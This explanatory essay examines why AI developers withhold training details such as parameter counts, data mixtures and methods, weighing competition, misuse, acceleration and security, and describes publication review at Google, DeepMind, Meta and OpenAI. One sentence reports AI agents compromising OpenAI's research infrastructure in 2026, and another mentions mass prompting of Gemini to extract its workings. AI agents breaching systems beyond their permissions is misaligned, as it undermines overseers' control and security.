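The 20-to-1 ratio is also an incomplete guide to choosing a model's size and token count. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio gives the lowest training error for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer that expects heavy use may train a smaller model for longer, as Meta did when it trained its 7-billion-parameter Llama on a trillion tokens. A competitor that knew a current model's size and token count would therefore have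 a hint of how much use its developer expected.

### Data mixtures

A developer has to train a model on a data mixture to learn whether it works. GPT-3's mixture had five sources. Testing three possible shares for each of four sources, with the fifth making up the remainder, would take 81 training runs. Developers can run such tests on small models, but the results may not hold for a large one. A published table of the shares would give a competitor a good starting point without those tests. There is no known public estimate of how many runs it would save.

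A competitor that learned each source's share of the training data could copy those shares only for sources it also had. It can download Common Crawl, but not people's conversations with ChatGPT or an archive that OpenAI has licensed. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) names proprietary data as one reason a leading company's progress might not spread to the rest of the industry. The competitor would also need to know how the developer filtered each source.

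Sutskever's remark that "training data is technology" therefore reasonably describes the exact share of each data source and the filters, but it is much less convincing for a plain list of sources. The list could reveal a supplier worth approaching to competitors, though a developer could leave that name out.

### Secrets that fit in a few lines of code

At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), Amodei said that many algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better) are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking the US government for help against Chinese industrial espionage, so he had a reason to put the value high. He didn't give an example or explain the figure.

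The claim is plausible, though, because finding a method costs much more than using it. The developer pays for every failed experiment, while a competitor that reads about the result only has to write the code and check that it works.

Türkoğlu gives an example of how short the code can be. In a popular software library, the attention code for Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from Llama's by an optional setting that is off by default and a step called QK-norm, which Alibaba added to keep training stable. Adding QK-norm takes two new lines of code and changes to two others. Other researchers had publicly described QK-norm in 2023, and the Qwen3 report credits them.

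A technical report often leaves readers unsure which changes are worth copying. The reports in Türkoğlu's sample made 73 claims of a new architecture or training method. Only 19 were backed by a comparison in which the developer trained the model with and without the new part while keeping model size, data and number of tokens the same. Another 20 had comparisons that also changed other things, and 34 had no comparison. Earlier researchers had tested many proposed changes to the Transformer in one shared codebase and found that most didn't improve it. A competitor would therefore gain a great deal from evidence that a method works, which even developers that publish their methods often leave out.

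When Collison brought up the "$100 million secrets" on Cheeky Pint, Amodei said that simple ideas "tend to be independently discovered" or soon become common knowledge. He thought that as the field matured, more depended on know-how, such as the ability to build something very hard to engineer. Such knowledge is harder to leak because a team holds it collectively.

A technical report couldn't give away much of the know-how that takes a whole team to apply, because it wouldn't fit. Short secrets would fit, but Amodei expects competitors to find those anyway, so leaving them out only delays competitors. This weakens the case for secrecy in technical reports.

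According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers have to design an improvement, build the tests and infrastructure to try it at scale, catch the bugs and fit it into a main training run, and a failure at any point can hold up everything else. OpenAI promised to stay open about its progress in automating this work "while balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information". It also reported that experiments per researcher reached their highest level in August 2026 since it began counting in January 2025. If its competitors are speeding up too, they will rediscover short secrets sooner.

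### How long an advantage lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI explains the value of a secret in terms of effective compute, which its *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A developer with ten times its competitor's compute and a secret method that makes training three times as efficient has 30 times as much effective compute. If it publishes the method and both sides use it equally well, its advantage falls from 30-fold to tenfold. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a trick that helps everyone equally does not change a tenfold compute gap.

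*Two AI Metrics Diverged* cites a finding that much algorithmic progress yields larger gains for models trained with more compute. Publishing a method with this property would mainly help other large developers, the competitors a company like OpenAI worries about.

Such advantages can also be measured in time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of how fast training is becoming more efficient. In one, the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months. In the other two, efficiency grows about threefold and fourfold a year. On these figures, a secret that halves the compute needed for training is worth six to eight months of the field's ordinary progress.

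The evidence on how quickly methods spread is mixed. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others, and concluded that diffusion "may be slower than often assumed". But the 61-fold difference was between Microsoft and small developers, and the gaps were widest among smaller models. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the estimated advantage over small developers was not statistically significant. Efficiency also varied within companies. After allowing for developer and release date, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. A company that applied the same secrets to every model wouldn't produce such uneven results.

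Comparisons of finished models suggest faster spread. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that the gap was three to six months and that "the moat is shrinking". But these are gaps in overall ability, and a follower can close them without learning the leader's methods. It can buy chips, do its own research or train on the leader's outputs. Leaving details out of a technical report offers little protection against someone using a model's outputs to copy it. Fast Company Middle East reports that someone allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out why it worked so well.

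*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) tries to separate a follower's own research from diffusion, the progress it owes to the leader. It assumes that the follower's research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap is left. If the leader stopped, the follower would catch up after

ln(1 + u) ÷ δ months

where δ is the share that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. The follower slows down as it gets closer, because there is less left to learn. The model takes its catch-up time of about 12 months from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Diffusion then accounts for 94% of the follower's initial progress if the leader is four months ahead, 80% if it is six months ahead and 58% if it is eight.

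These percentages depend heavily on the assumed catch-up time, which is untested because no leading developer has stopped for long enough. If a follower six months behind needed eight months instead of 12, the same formula would give a share of about 45%. The model also uses a single figure for diffusion, so it doesn't separate the effect of publications from that of leaks or imitation.

Competitors can also learn withheld details from staff who change jobs. Amodei said Anthropic tells employees only the secrets they need to know, and he described keeping staff as one of the most important protections. He claimed that Anthropic had the highest retention rate of any AI company but admitted there was still leakage. There is no known public estimate of how much departing staff take with them. What they take reaches particular competitors and not the public, so outside researchers may not know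 about a method that several companies already use.

### Why DeepSeek publishes its methods

Some companies publish methods their rivals can use, despite the competitive argument for secrecy. DeepSeek has described two well-known ones in detail. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute and scores each answer against other answers to the same question. Epoch AI cites both as signs of "great research taste", a reputation a company can't earn from methods it keeps secret.

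Amodei told the CFR audience that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match the engineering innovations of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He had a reason to stress the threat, since he was arguing for limits on chip exports to China at the time, but a rival's chief executive rarely gives a young company such praise.

In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that publishing helps the company recruit. He argued that a lead built on secrecy is temporary, that the company loses little by publishing, and that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work. An open-weight developer has less to lose by describing its architecture, since anyone who downloads the model can already see it. This applies to MLA, which is part of the architecture, but not to GRPO, a training procedure that the downloaded files don't plainly reveal.

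Adoption is easier to measure. In the library that Türkoğlu examined, other models' code reuses 13 core blocks from DeepSeek-V3, more than from any model except Llama, which has 80. Each reuse makes it a little easier for engineers to work with DeepSeek's designs, although Türkoğlu cautions that the count measures shared code, not influence. Adoption also doesn't guarantee that a company will stay open. Meta had by far the most widely reused code and still released Muse Spark without weights.

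DeepSeek is also selective about what it shares. It seems keen to publish its methods but not its data, since the audit of open-weight families found that it had disclosed less about pretraining in its recent releases. Amodei said that Anthropic had published all its work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as a public good. He also said that this research had no commercial value for its first four years, so Anthropic gave up little by sharing it.

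### Where the competitive argument is strong

The competitive argument for withholding details is strongest for a recent training method that the developer has shown to work, and for the exact shares and filters of a data mixture, because either would let a competitor skip experiments that the developer had to pay for. It is weak for compute, especially a rounded figure, because competitors can already estimate the amount and would need money to match it. OpenAI advertised the number of chips it used for Astra. The argument for withholding a parameter count falls in between, since the count reveals something about the developer's margins but only matters while the model is on sale.

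Even good reasons for withholding a detail stop applying over time. OpenAI released GPT-4 more than three years ago and is not known to have published its size, though competitors have long since released better models. Some of GPT-4's design may survive in newer models, which would be a reason to keep that part private. OpenAI could have protected its lead by withholding the other figures for a year or two and then publishing them.

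## Can publishing training details make AI more dangerous?

OpenAI expected to publish less long before it had a product that rivals wanted to copy. In its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, OpenAI said that it published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It didn't spell out those concerns. Three separate arguments could justify them:

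- **Misuse:** a malicious person could follow a published recipe to build a harmful model.
- **Acceleration:** a published method speeds up the whole field, which leaves less time to make models safe before they become dangerous.
- **Security:** developers guard a model's weights (its trained parameters) to keep the model from thieves and hostile states. A state that knows how the developer trained the model could build its own.

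Each argument concerns a different reader of a technical report. How useful a detail is can depend on whether that reader is a criminal with little money, another AI company or a government with its own data centres.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but its standing is unclear. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), set out five principles for the company in *Our principles*, which doesn't mention the Charter or the publication of research. In June, OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda that these principles guide its work. Altman promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but the company isn't known to have said whether the five principles replace those in the Charter.

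### What OpenAI withheld with GPT-2

OpenAI acted on the misuse argument in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-4 that could write coherent paragraphs. It said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it wouldn't release the trained model because of possible malicious uses, such as fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Instead, it released a much smaller version as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Over nine months it released versions with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and finally 1.5 billion parameters, using what it learned from the smaller ones to decide how to handle the larger ones.

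OpenAI disclosed GPT-2's parameter counts during those nine months. It also disclosed that it had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It held back the larger versions' weights and, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the datasets. In 2019, OpenAI evidently thought it could safely publish the size of a model it considered too risky to release. Four years later, it cited safety as a reason for omitting details about GPT-4, including its size.

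OpenAI's published description of GPT-2 was enough for others to rebuild it. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and released their version, partly to show that a malicious actor could do the same. A student at the Technical University of Munich also replicated it, but decided against publishing after talking to other researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, accepted that "security through obscurity" would no longer work, because OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions.

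Very few people could afford to do this with a current model. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, repeating GPT-3's training would take about 218,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $440,000. A model trained with a thousand times as much compute would cost about $440 million, not counting staff, data or failed experiments. A lone criminal couldn't afford that, even with a complete recipe. But the price falls over time, and a developer can't take back a recipe it has published. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, as one estimate has it, the same model would cost less than $2 million after five years.

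Solaiman and colleagues looked for the misuse of GPT-2 that OpenAI had feared by monitoring public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse the model but no evidence that anyone had done so. Those people showed little technical understanding, and there was less discussion by the time OpenAI released the second version in May. The monitoring couldn't rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe. Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2's weights "misplaced", although he credits it with leading OpenAI to its strategy of releasing increasingly capable models step by step.

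GPT-2 is a poor guide to the danger of more capable models. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), a clip from a talk, Sutskever argued that nobody should open-source a model that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, including renting the space and hiring the technicians.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

OpenAI took the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually warns the software's maker before publishing. Critics of the GPT-2 decision drew on the same field when they argued that defenders need access to a threat to study it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubted that lessons from software flaws carry over to AI, and worked out what determines whether publication makes AI more dangerous.

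A publication helps an attacker only if they can use the knowledge and wouldn't have obtained it anyway. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls into this zone depends on what the developer releases. A scientific insight helps strong research groups that hadn't quite reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled people who couldn't have written it from the paper, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

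Defenders benefit from a publication if they learn something new from it, a defence exists and they can spread that defence easily. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because a company can often write a patch within weeks and install it over the internet. Defences against AI are often harder to spread because the weakness is a social habit, such as trusting a familiar voice, that no company can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone.

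Software that detects AI-generated material has limits. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" describes filtering the output of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, through Grover's own detector. The articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse on balance in "a significant fraction of cases". They favour withholding a detail when likely attackers could use it but not discover it themselves, and when defenders either already know it or have no practical way to fix the problem. They favour publishing when attackers already have the knowledge or when defenders can quickly use it to develop a fix. They rejected the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing,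 and proposed that researchers ask what they would want the whole field to do.

This argument relied on examples rather than measurements. It also considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and outsiders' ability to hold AI companies accountable. A developer could therefore accept that publishing a detail carries some security risk and still have good reason to publish it.

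### Less time for safety work

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI warned of "acceleration risk", the danger that a race between developers could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. It gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety research and testing before the launch.

OpenAI also recruited forecasters with good track records and asked them how changes to the launch would affect acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, as would a quieter publicity campaign than GPT-3's. OpenAI listed timing, publicity and the method of commercialisation as examples of the choices the forecasters considered, but not the publication of technical details. It described the forecasting as experimental and warned that quiet publicity has limited effect when people can try a new ability for themselves. The forecasts support a later,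 quieter launch but provide little evidence about whether learning GPT-4's size would have helped anyone go faster.

Anthropic had published a more specific policy in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), six days before GPT-4 came out. The company said that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It defined capabilities research as work that makes models better at tasks in general, such as making language models more efficient or improving reinforcement learning. The statement was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026, and the company isn't known to have changed the policy.

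Anthropic's policy clearly covers an efficient training method but doesn't obviously cover a parameter count, which is a fact about a product rather than research. Capabilities research is also hard to separate from the safety research that Anthropic does publish. RLHF, for example, makes a model better behaved but also more useful to customers, and Anthropic acknowledged that people debate whether developing it was safety research.

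Anthropic also held back the first version of Claude. It trained the model in spring 2022, used it for safety research and began deploying it only when public models had become nearly as good. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it wouldn't push the frontier. The company later released models that it described as pushing the frontier, such as Claude 3 Opus. If OpenAI's forecasters were right about the effect of launches, these releases may have sped up the race even though Anthropic kept its methods private.

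In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained how publishing could leave less time for safety. He thought sharing code and algorithms would probably speed up AI development, but only modestly. He was more concerned that it would bring competitors closer together. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the leader.

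In a close race, the leader can't pause without being overtaken. Bostrom imagined a safety mechanism that takes another six months to build and test once the rest of an advanced AI system is working. A team that does this work could lose its lead to a less careful one, as could a team whose safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* makes a similar point with a Dr. Good, who publishes the principles of AI but delays building a superintelligence until it is safe, and a Dr. Amoral, who downloads the plans and builds one immediately.

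This argument favours withholding a detail only if publishing it would shrink the lead and the leader would otherwise use that time for safety. Bostrom pointed out that information released many years before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness does less harm than late openness. He also recognised that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. Preventing such a monopoly was one of the stated motivations for founding OpenAI.

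By the estimates given earlier, a method that halves the compute needed for training puts a developer ahead by about the length of the pause in Bostrom's example. Publishing the method could shorten the developer's lead by that much, unless competitors had already found something equally good.

OpenAI's pause in 2026 shows why a lead doesn't automatically give a developer more time for safety work. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In August, it further restricted Astra because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell another 59% in the following week, but the number assigned to other models rose 17%. That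 rise offset about 85% of the fall, so most of the computing power taken from Astra went to other models.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki wanted AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. To address acceleration, OpenAI also proposed that the law require developers to report publicly on their progress towards AI that improves itself. Bostrom had similarly thought that openness about capabilities and plans would help society prepare, and that developers could provide it without publishing technical details or code.

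### What guarding the weights is meant to prevent

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the finished model immediately, given enough hardware. Keeping weights secret is difficult. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered only as a hosted service, but whose weights leaked 12 days later.

A government that fails to steal a model could train a similar one from a published recipe, if it had enough chips. The recipe is in one respect more useful than the weights, because a team that understands the method can use it again for the next model. But it takes much longer to use, and the team needs data, months of computing time and engineers who know what to do when a training run goes wrong. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI listed the transfer of tacit knowledge between scientists among the factors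 that can accelerate AI development, but a technical report would contain little of this know-how.

The security argument for withholding a training method is strongest when the method is efficient and the hostile state is short of chips. A method that halves the compute would let that state train the same model with half as many chips, which would undo part of the effect of export controls. The argument also depends on the developer's internal security, because omitting the method from a public report won't keep it from spies who can copy training code and internal documents from the company's network.

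Developers have said less about this argument than about misuse or acceleration. In its Charter and again in September 2026, OpenAI named security as a limit on what it would disclose about its research, but it didn't explain what it meant by "security" either time.

A parameter count would be of very little help to someone trying to steal a model. It would reveal the approximate size of the file containing the model's weights, since a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes. But a thief who has reached the file can see how large it is. The location of a computing site is more useful to someone planning sabotage, and OpenAI advertised where it trained Astra.

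### Which details help whom

The table applies the three arguments to the training details. Its entries are inferences from the conditions that Bostrom, Shevlane and Dafoe set out, because no known study has measured the effect of publishing each detail.

| Detail | Use to a malicious person | Use to other developers | Use to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Almost none | Small; a hint about design and running costs | Small |
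| Training compute | Almost none | Small; shows how much a result cost | Small; helps it plan how many chips to buy |
| Hardware | Almost none | Small | Moderate if it includes the location |
| Architecture | Small without weights or money | Moderate if the design is new | Moderate if the design is new |
| Efficient training method | Small now, but larger as costs fall | Large | Large if it lacks chips |
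| Data mixture | Small | Moderate to large if exact | Moderate to large if it can get the data |
| Removal of dangerous material | Depends on the level of detail | Helps them make their own models safer | Depends on the level of detail |

A parameter count alone gives a malicious actor no instructions. Someone who learns that a model has a trillion parameters still needs the data, the method and the money to train one. Organisations with all three can choose a size by running their own experiments, so few people or organisations would both need the published number and be able to use it. A competitor can learn more from the count if the number of training tokens is also published, but a criminal couldn't learn how to make a weapon from the two figures together.

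An efficient training method is different because it makes every later model cheaper to train. If it halved the compute, the $440,000 replica of GPT-3 would cost $220,000, which more groups could afford. Defenders gain less because cheaper training doesn't show them how to prevent misuse. Safety researchers with small budgets could train better models for their experiments, but all three arguments still favour caution. The commercial case for secrecy is also strong, so a developer could have several reasons for withholding the method.

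Descriptions of how a developer removed dangerous material from its training data can help both defenders and attackers. Suppose a developer filters out documents about making biological weapons. Other developers could copy the filter, and outside testers could check how well it worked. If the developer reported that the filter caught 95% of 10,000 dangerous documents, testers would know that about 500 remained and that the model might have learned from them. But an attacker could use a list of the removed documents to find and study them, or train an open-weight model on them to restore the missing knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe call this problem transferability, meaning that attackers can sometimes use defensive knowledge for their own purposes.

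A developer can avoid much of this risk by choosing which details to publish. The subjects it filtered, the general method and the error rate mostly help defenders, while the exact search terms and the titles of removed documents are more useful to attackers. OpenAI took roughly this approach with GPT-4, disclosing how it had filtered out erotic text but not its word lists.

### What safety researchers lose

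Safety researchers need many of the same details. They have to know which data the developer removed to find out whether filtering prevents a dangerous ability. They also need the size and training compute of several models to study how an ability grows with scale.

Bostrom gave two reasons to think outsiders are especially valuable in safety work. First, a developer gets regular, objective feedback on how capable its system is but much less on how safe it is, so it can more easily fool itself about safety. Outsiders are less likely to share its blind spots. Second, safety benefits everyone, so outside researchers and their funders may devote more of their effort to it than a company would. He considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it didn't reveal too much else.

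Developers can reply that they could share the details with researchers privately. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2, letting four research organisations study the larger versions before their release, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output. Sharing a training method only with vetted researchers can protect it from criminals and competitors far better than publishing it, so private sharing largely answers all three arguments.

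Private sharing also has drawbacks. OpenAI needed extensive negotiations to reach its GPT-2 agreements, and it gave its partners access to the model, which is different from access to training records. Researchers may also avoid publishing unflattering results if the developer can end their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral third party should choose who gets early access.

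Even a neutral body that controls access to training details can only admit people who apply or whom it thinks to invite. Ben Schmidt could criticise GPT-2's training data without anyone's permission because OpenAI had published how it chose the web pages while it was still withholding the model.

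## Who inside a company decides what is published?

Researchers at frontier developers write papers under their own names, but their employers can approve, delay, change or block them through an internal process called publication review. Journalists have described this process at Google, Meta and OpenAI, largely from interviews with unnamed staff. When a company launches a model, it also publishes a technical report or system card in its own name. Much less is publicly known about who drafts a system card and who decides to leave out a parameter count.

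### DeepMind's review committee

DeepMind published an account of its review process before its commercial rivalry with OpenAI became intense. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes an Institutional Review Committee that met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, policy staff, and safety and security experts. They could suggest changing or slowing research, or recommend seeking outside advice.

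The example was AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts, who concluded that releasing it wouldn't make it much easier to cause harm with proteins. DeepMind had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, but the experts persuaded it to include them. The committee then endorsed two papers in *Nature*, open-source code and a free database of predictions.

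DeepMind chose a flattering example. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues discussed benefits and possible harms but not competitors, and they didn't describe any paper that the committee had stopped. *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* (Belias, 2024), a set of slides from a Google DeepMind policy manager, describes a Responsibility and Safety Council with a similar job. The company has therefore documented that a committee reviews research for harm, but most of what is known about its commercial review comes from staff.

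### Google's review of sensitive topics

Google's other AI researchers, who were separate from DeepMind until 2023, already had to submit their papers for a review that covered trade secrets. In 2020, Google added a second review for "sensitive topics". Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters reprint, describes internal web pages that told researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before studying subjects such as facial analysis. Other sensitive topics included China, the oil industry, content recommendation systems, and bias in Google's own services.

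In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers who wrote a study on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and they removed every reference to Google products. In another paper, researchers softened a remark about Google Translate's mistakes.

Google's reviewers also spent a long time on a paper about training data. The researchers found that an AI system could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text it was trained on, including a page from a Harry Potter novel. According to a person familiar with the matter, a draft explained how this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. After company reviews that involved more than 100 email exchanges, the researchers removed the discussion of legal risks, and Google published the paper with the technical finding still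 included.

Reuters had access to internal web pages, a draft and correspondence as well as interviews, so its account is stronger than one based on interviews alone. Google declined to comment.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote a paper about the risks of large language models with colleagues at Google and the University of Washington. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) quotes their warning that "undocumented training data perpetuates harm without recourse". Google objected to the paper's publication, and the dispute became public in December 2020. Gebru left the company. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

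Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, said that a cross-functional team had found Gebru's paper below the company's standard, and that it ignored recent work on making models more energy-efficient and less biased. He also complained that the authors had allowed only a day for internal review instead of the required two weeks. But staff wrote in a letter, reported by Vice, that 41% of approvals came after the deadline and that Google had approved Gebru's paper the day after she submitted it. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures, "never for the quality of the literature review".

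If the letter and Le Roux are right, Google applied its rules unusually strictly to a paper that criticised an important part of its business. Their accounts don't establish why. The paper also didn't threaten Google's training secrets, since it criticised large models in general.

### DeepMind's delay for strategic papers

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. They said the changes were meant to protect the company's competitive edge.

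According to Berkowitz's summary of the report in *Shifting Tides*, the main change was a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also had to convince several people that a paper deserved publication. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* instead describes delays of up to six months, while ZDNet Korea describes a minimum of six. ZDNet Korea also relays a claim from insiders that publishing on generative AI had become practically impossible, which is hard to reconcile with an embargo that eventually ends.

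According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the scientists said DeepMind had held back papers that showed Google's models performing worse than competitors and papers that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Berkowitz cites a paper that compared Gemini unfavourably with GPT-4 and one about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. DeepMind reportedly blocked the ChatGPT paper to avoid looking hostile. As described, these papers would have embarrassed Google or OpenAI without revealing how Google trained Gemini. ITdaily also reports that DeepMind stopped papers containing sensitive information about the Gemini models. That information is closer to the details that Google omits from its model cards.

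DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed. It said the new process told researchers early which work they could publish, so they wouldn't waste effort, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. It also said it gave affected companies time to fix vulnerabilities before publishing them. That is a good reason to delay a paper about ChatGPT, but not to block it permanently. The number of papers is weak evidence about the embargo, because DeepMind could publish hundreds on biology or robotics while holding back the few that would help a competitor train a language model.

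Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that a current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times they couldn't imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper today. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI later built GPT on it. Chinchilla, whose result Meta soon used, would probably have counted as strategic too.

Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, said that commercial pressure meant some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He was speaking about the industry and didn't confirm the six-month rule. Google has since made him chair of DeepMind (Google, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*).

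A company can also limit publication before the review stage by choosing what its researchers work on, because they may have no time to write other papers. Fortune (2026) reported in August that some DeepMind researchers thought work on Gemini was displacing open-ended science.

Staff contracts may help explain why so much of this reporting relies on unnamed people. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that some of DeepMind's British staff objected to a clause that bars them from criticising Google for life. A Google executive told staff in October 2026 that the company wouldn't enforce it against people who leave. Google has removed the post-employment restriction from new hires' contracts but hasn't changed existing ones.

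### A hypothetical paper on a training method

Suppose a DeepMind team discovers a method that halves the compute needed to train a language model and finishes a paper about it in March. This invented example combines steps that Google documented or its staff reported between 2020 and 2025, but the order of the steps and their current form are uncertain.

1. The Responsibility and Safety Council considers possible harm. A security expert might object because the method would make later models cheaper to train.
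2. Reviewers check the paper for trade secrets. They would want to know whether Google uses the method in Gemini. If it works well, Google probably does or soon will.
3. Someone decides that the paper is strategic because it concerns generative AI and would help competitors. The team has to wait until September.
4. The team tries to persuade several people to approve publication. One might ask for the removal of a comparison in which Gemini does badly, and another might want to cut the settings that a competitor would need to repeat the experiment.
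5. In September, DeepMind publishes the full paper, publishes a shorter version or keeps it private.

The delay would help Google considerably. At the rates of progress given earlier, the field would become 1.7 to 2 times as efficient between March and September even without the paper. A competitor whose method was as efficient in March as Google's old one would by September need about as much compute as Google had needed in March with its new one. Publication in September would still help that competitor, because it could add the new method to its other improvements. An embargo therefore reduces the commercial harm from publishing, but reviewers who care only about competition would still have a reason to refuse in September.

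A Google team might get its paper approved sooner by testing the method on a small model unrelated to Gemini. Readers could then learn the method without finding out whether Google used it in a product or how large the product's model was. Even if Google published research papers freely, Gemini's model cards wouldn't necessarily include more training details.

### Meta's additional review

Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) had long been free to share its work. In 2025, The Information reported that Meta had begun to require an additional review before FAIR published research. Two people familiar with the matter described the new rule, and six said some members saw it as a restriction on their freedom. Meta was also pushing FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors.

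Yann LeCun, then chief scientist of FAIR, which he co-founded in 2013, was so unhappy with the review that he told colleagues in September that perhaps he should resign, according to two of the people. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* says that he was also reacting to Meta's choice of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory. LeCun had openly rejected large language models as the way forward, while Meta was investing heavily in them.

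Heise online's *FAIR* reports that a Meta spokesperson replied, "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". This is consistent with the report, since a reviewer can delay or change a paper without preventing its publication. But it means the evidence for a new review step at Meta is stronger than the evidence that anyone used it to suppress a paper.

The Llama models originated in FAIR's Paris team, according to heise online. Meta had documented the first Llama's data in unusual detail, so the additional review affected a laboratory with a record of openness about training. It is unclear whether the same reviewers had any say over Muse Spark's documents.

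### Unwelcome findings at OpenAI

OpenAI's best-known dispute over publication concerns research on AI's economic effects, not training details. In December 2025, Wired reported that the company had become more guarded about publishing research that showed economic harm, such as job losses. According to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025), Wired had four sources.

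Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who left OpenAI in September, wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). At least one other member of the team left. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that the company should discuss difficult subjects but, as the leading builder of AI, was expected to take responsibility for the outcomes. A spokesperson told Wired that OpenAI had expanded its economic research and that the team's analysis was rigorous.

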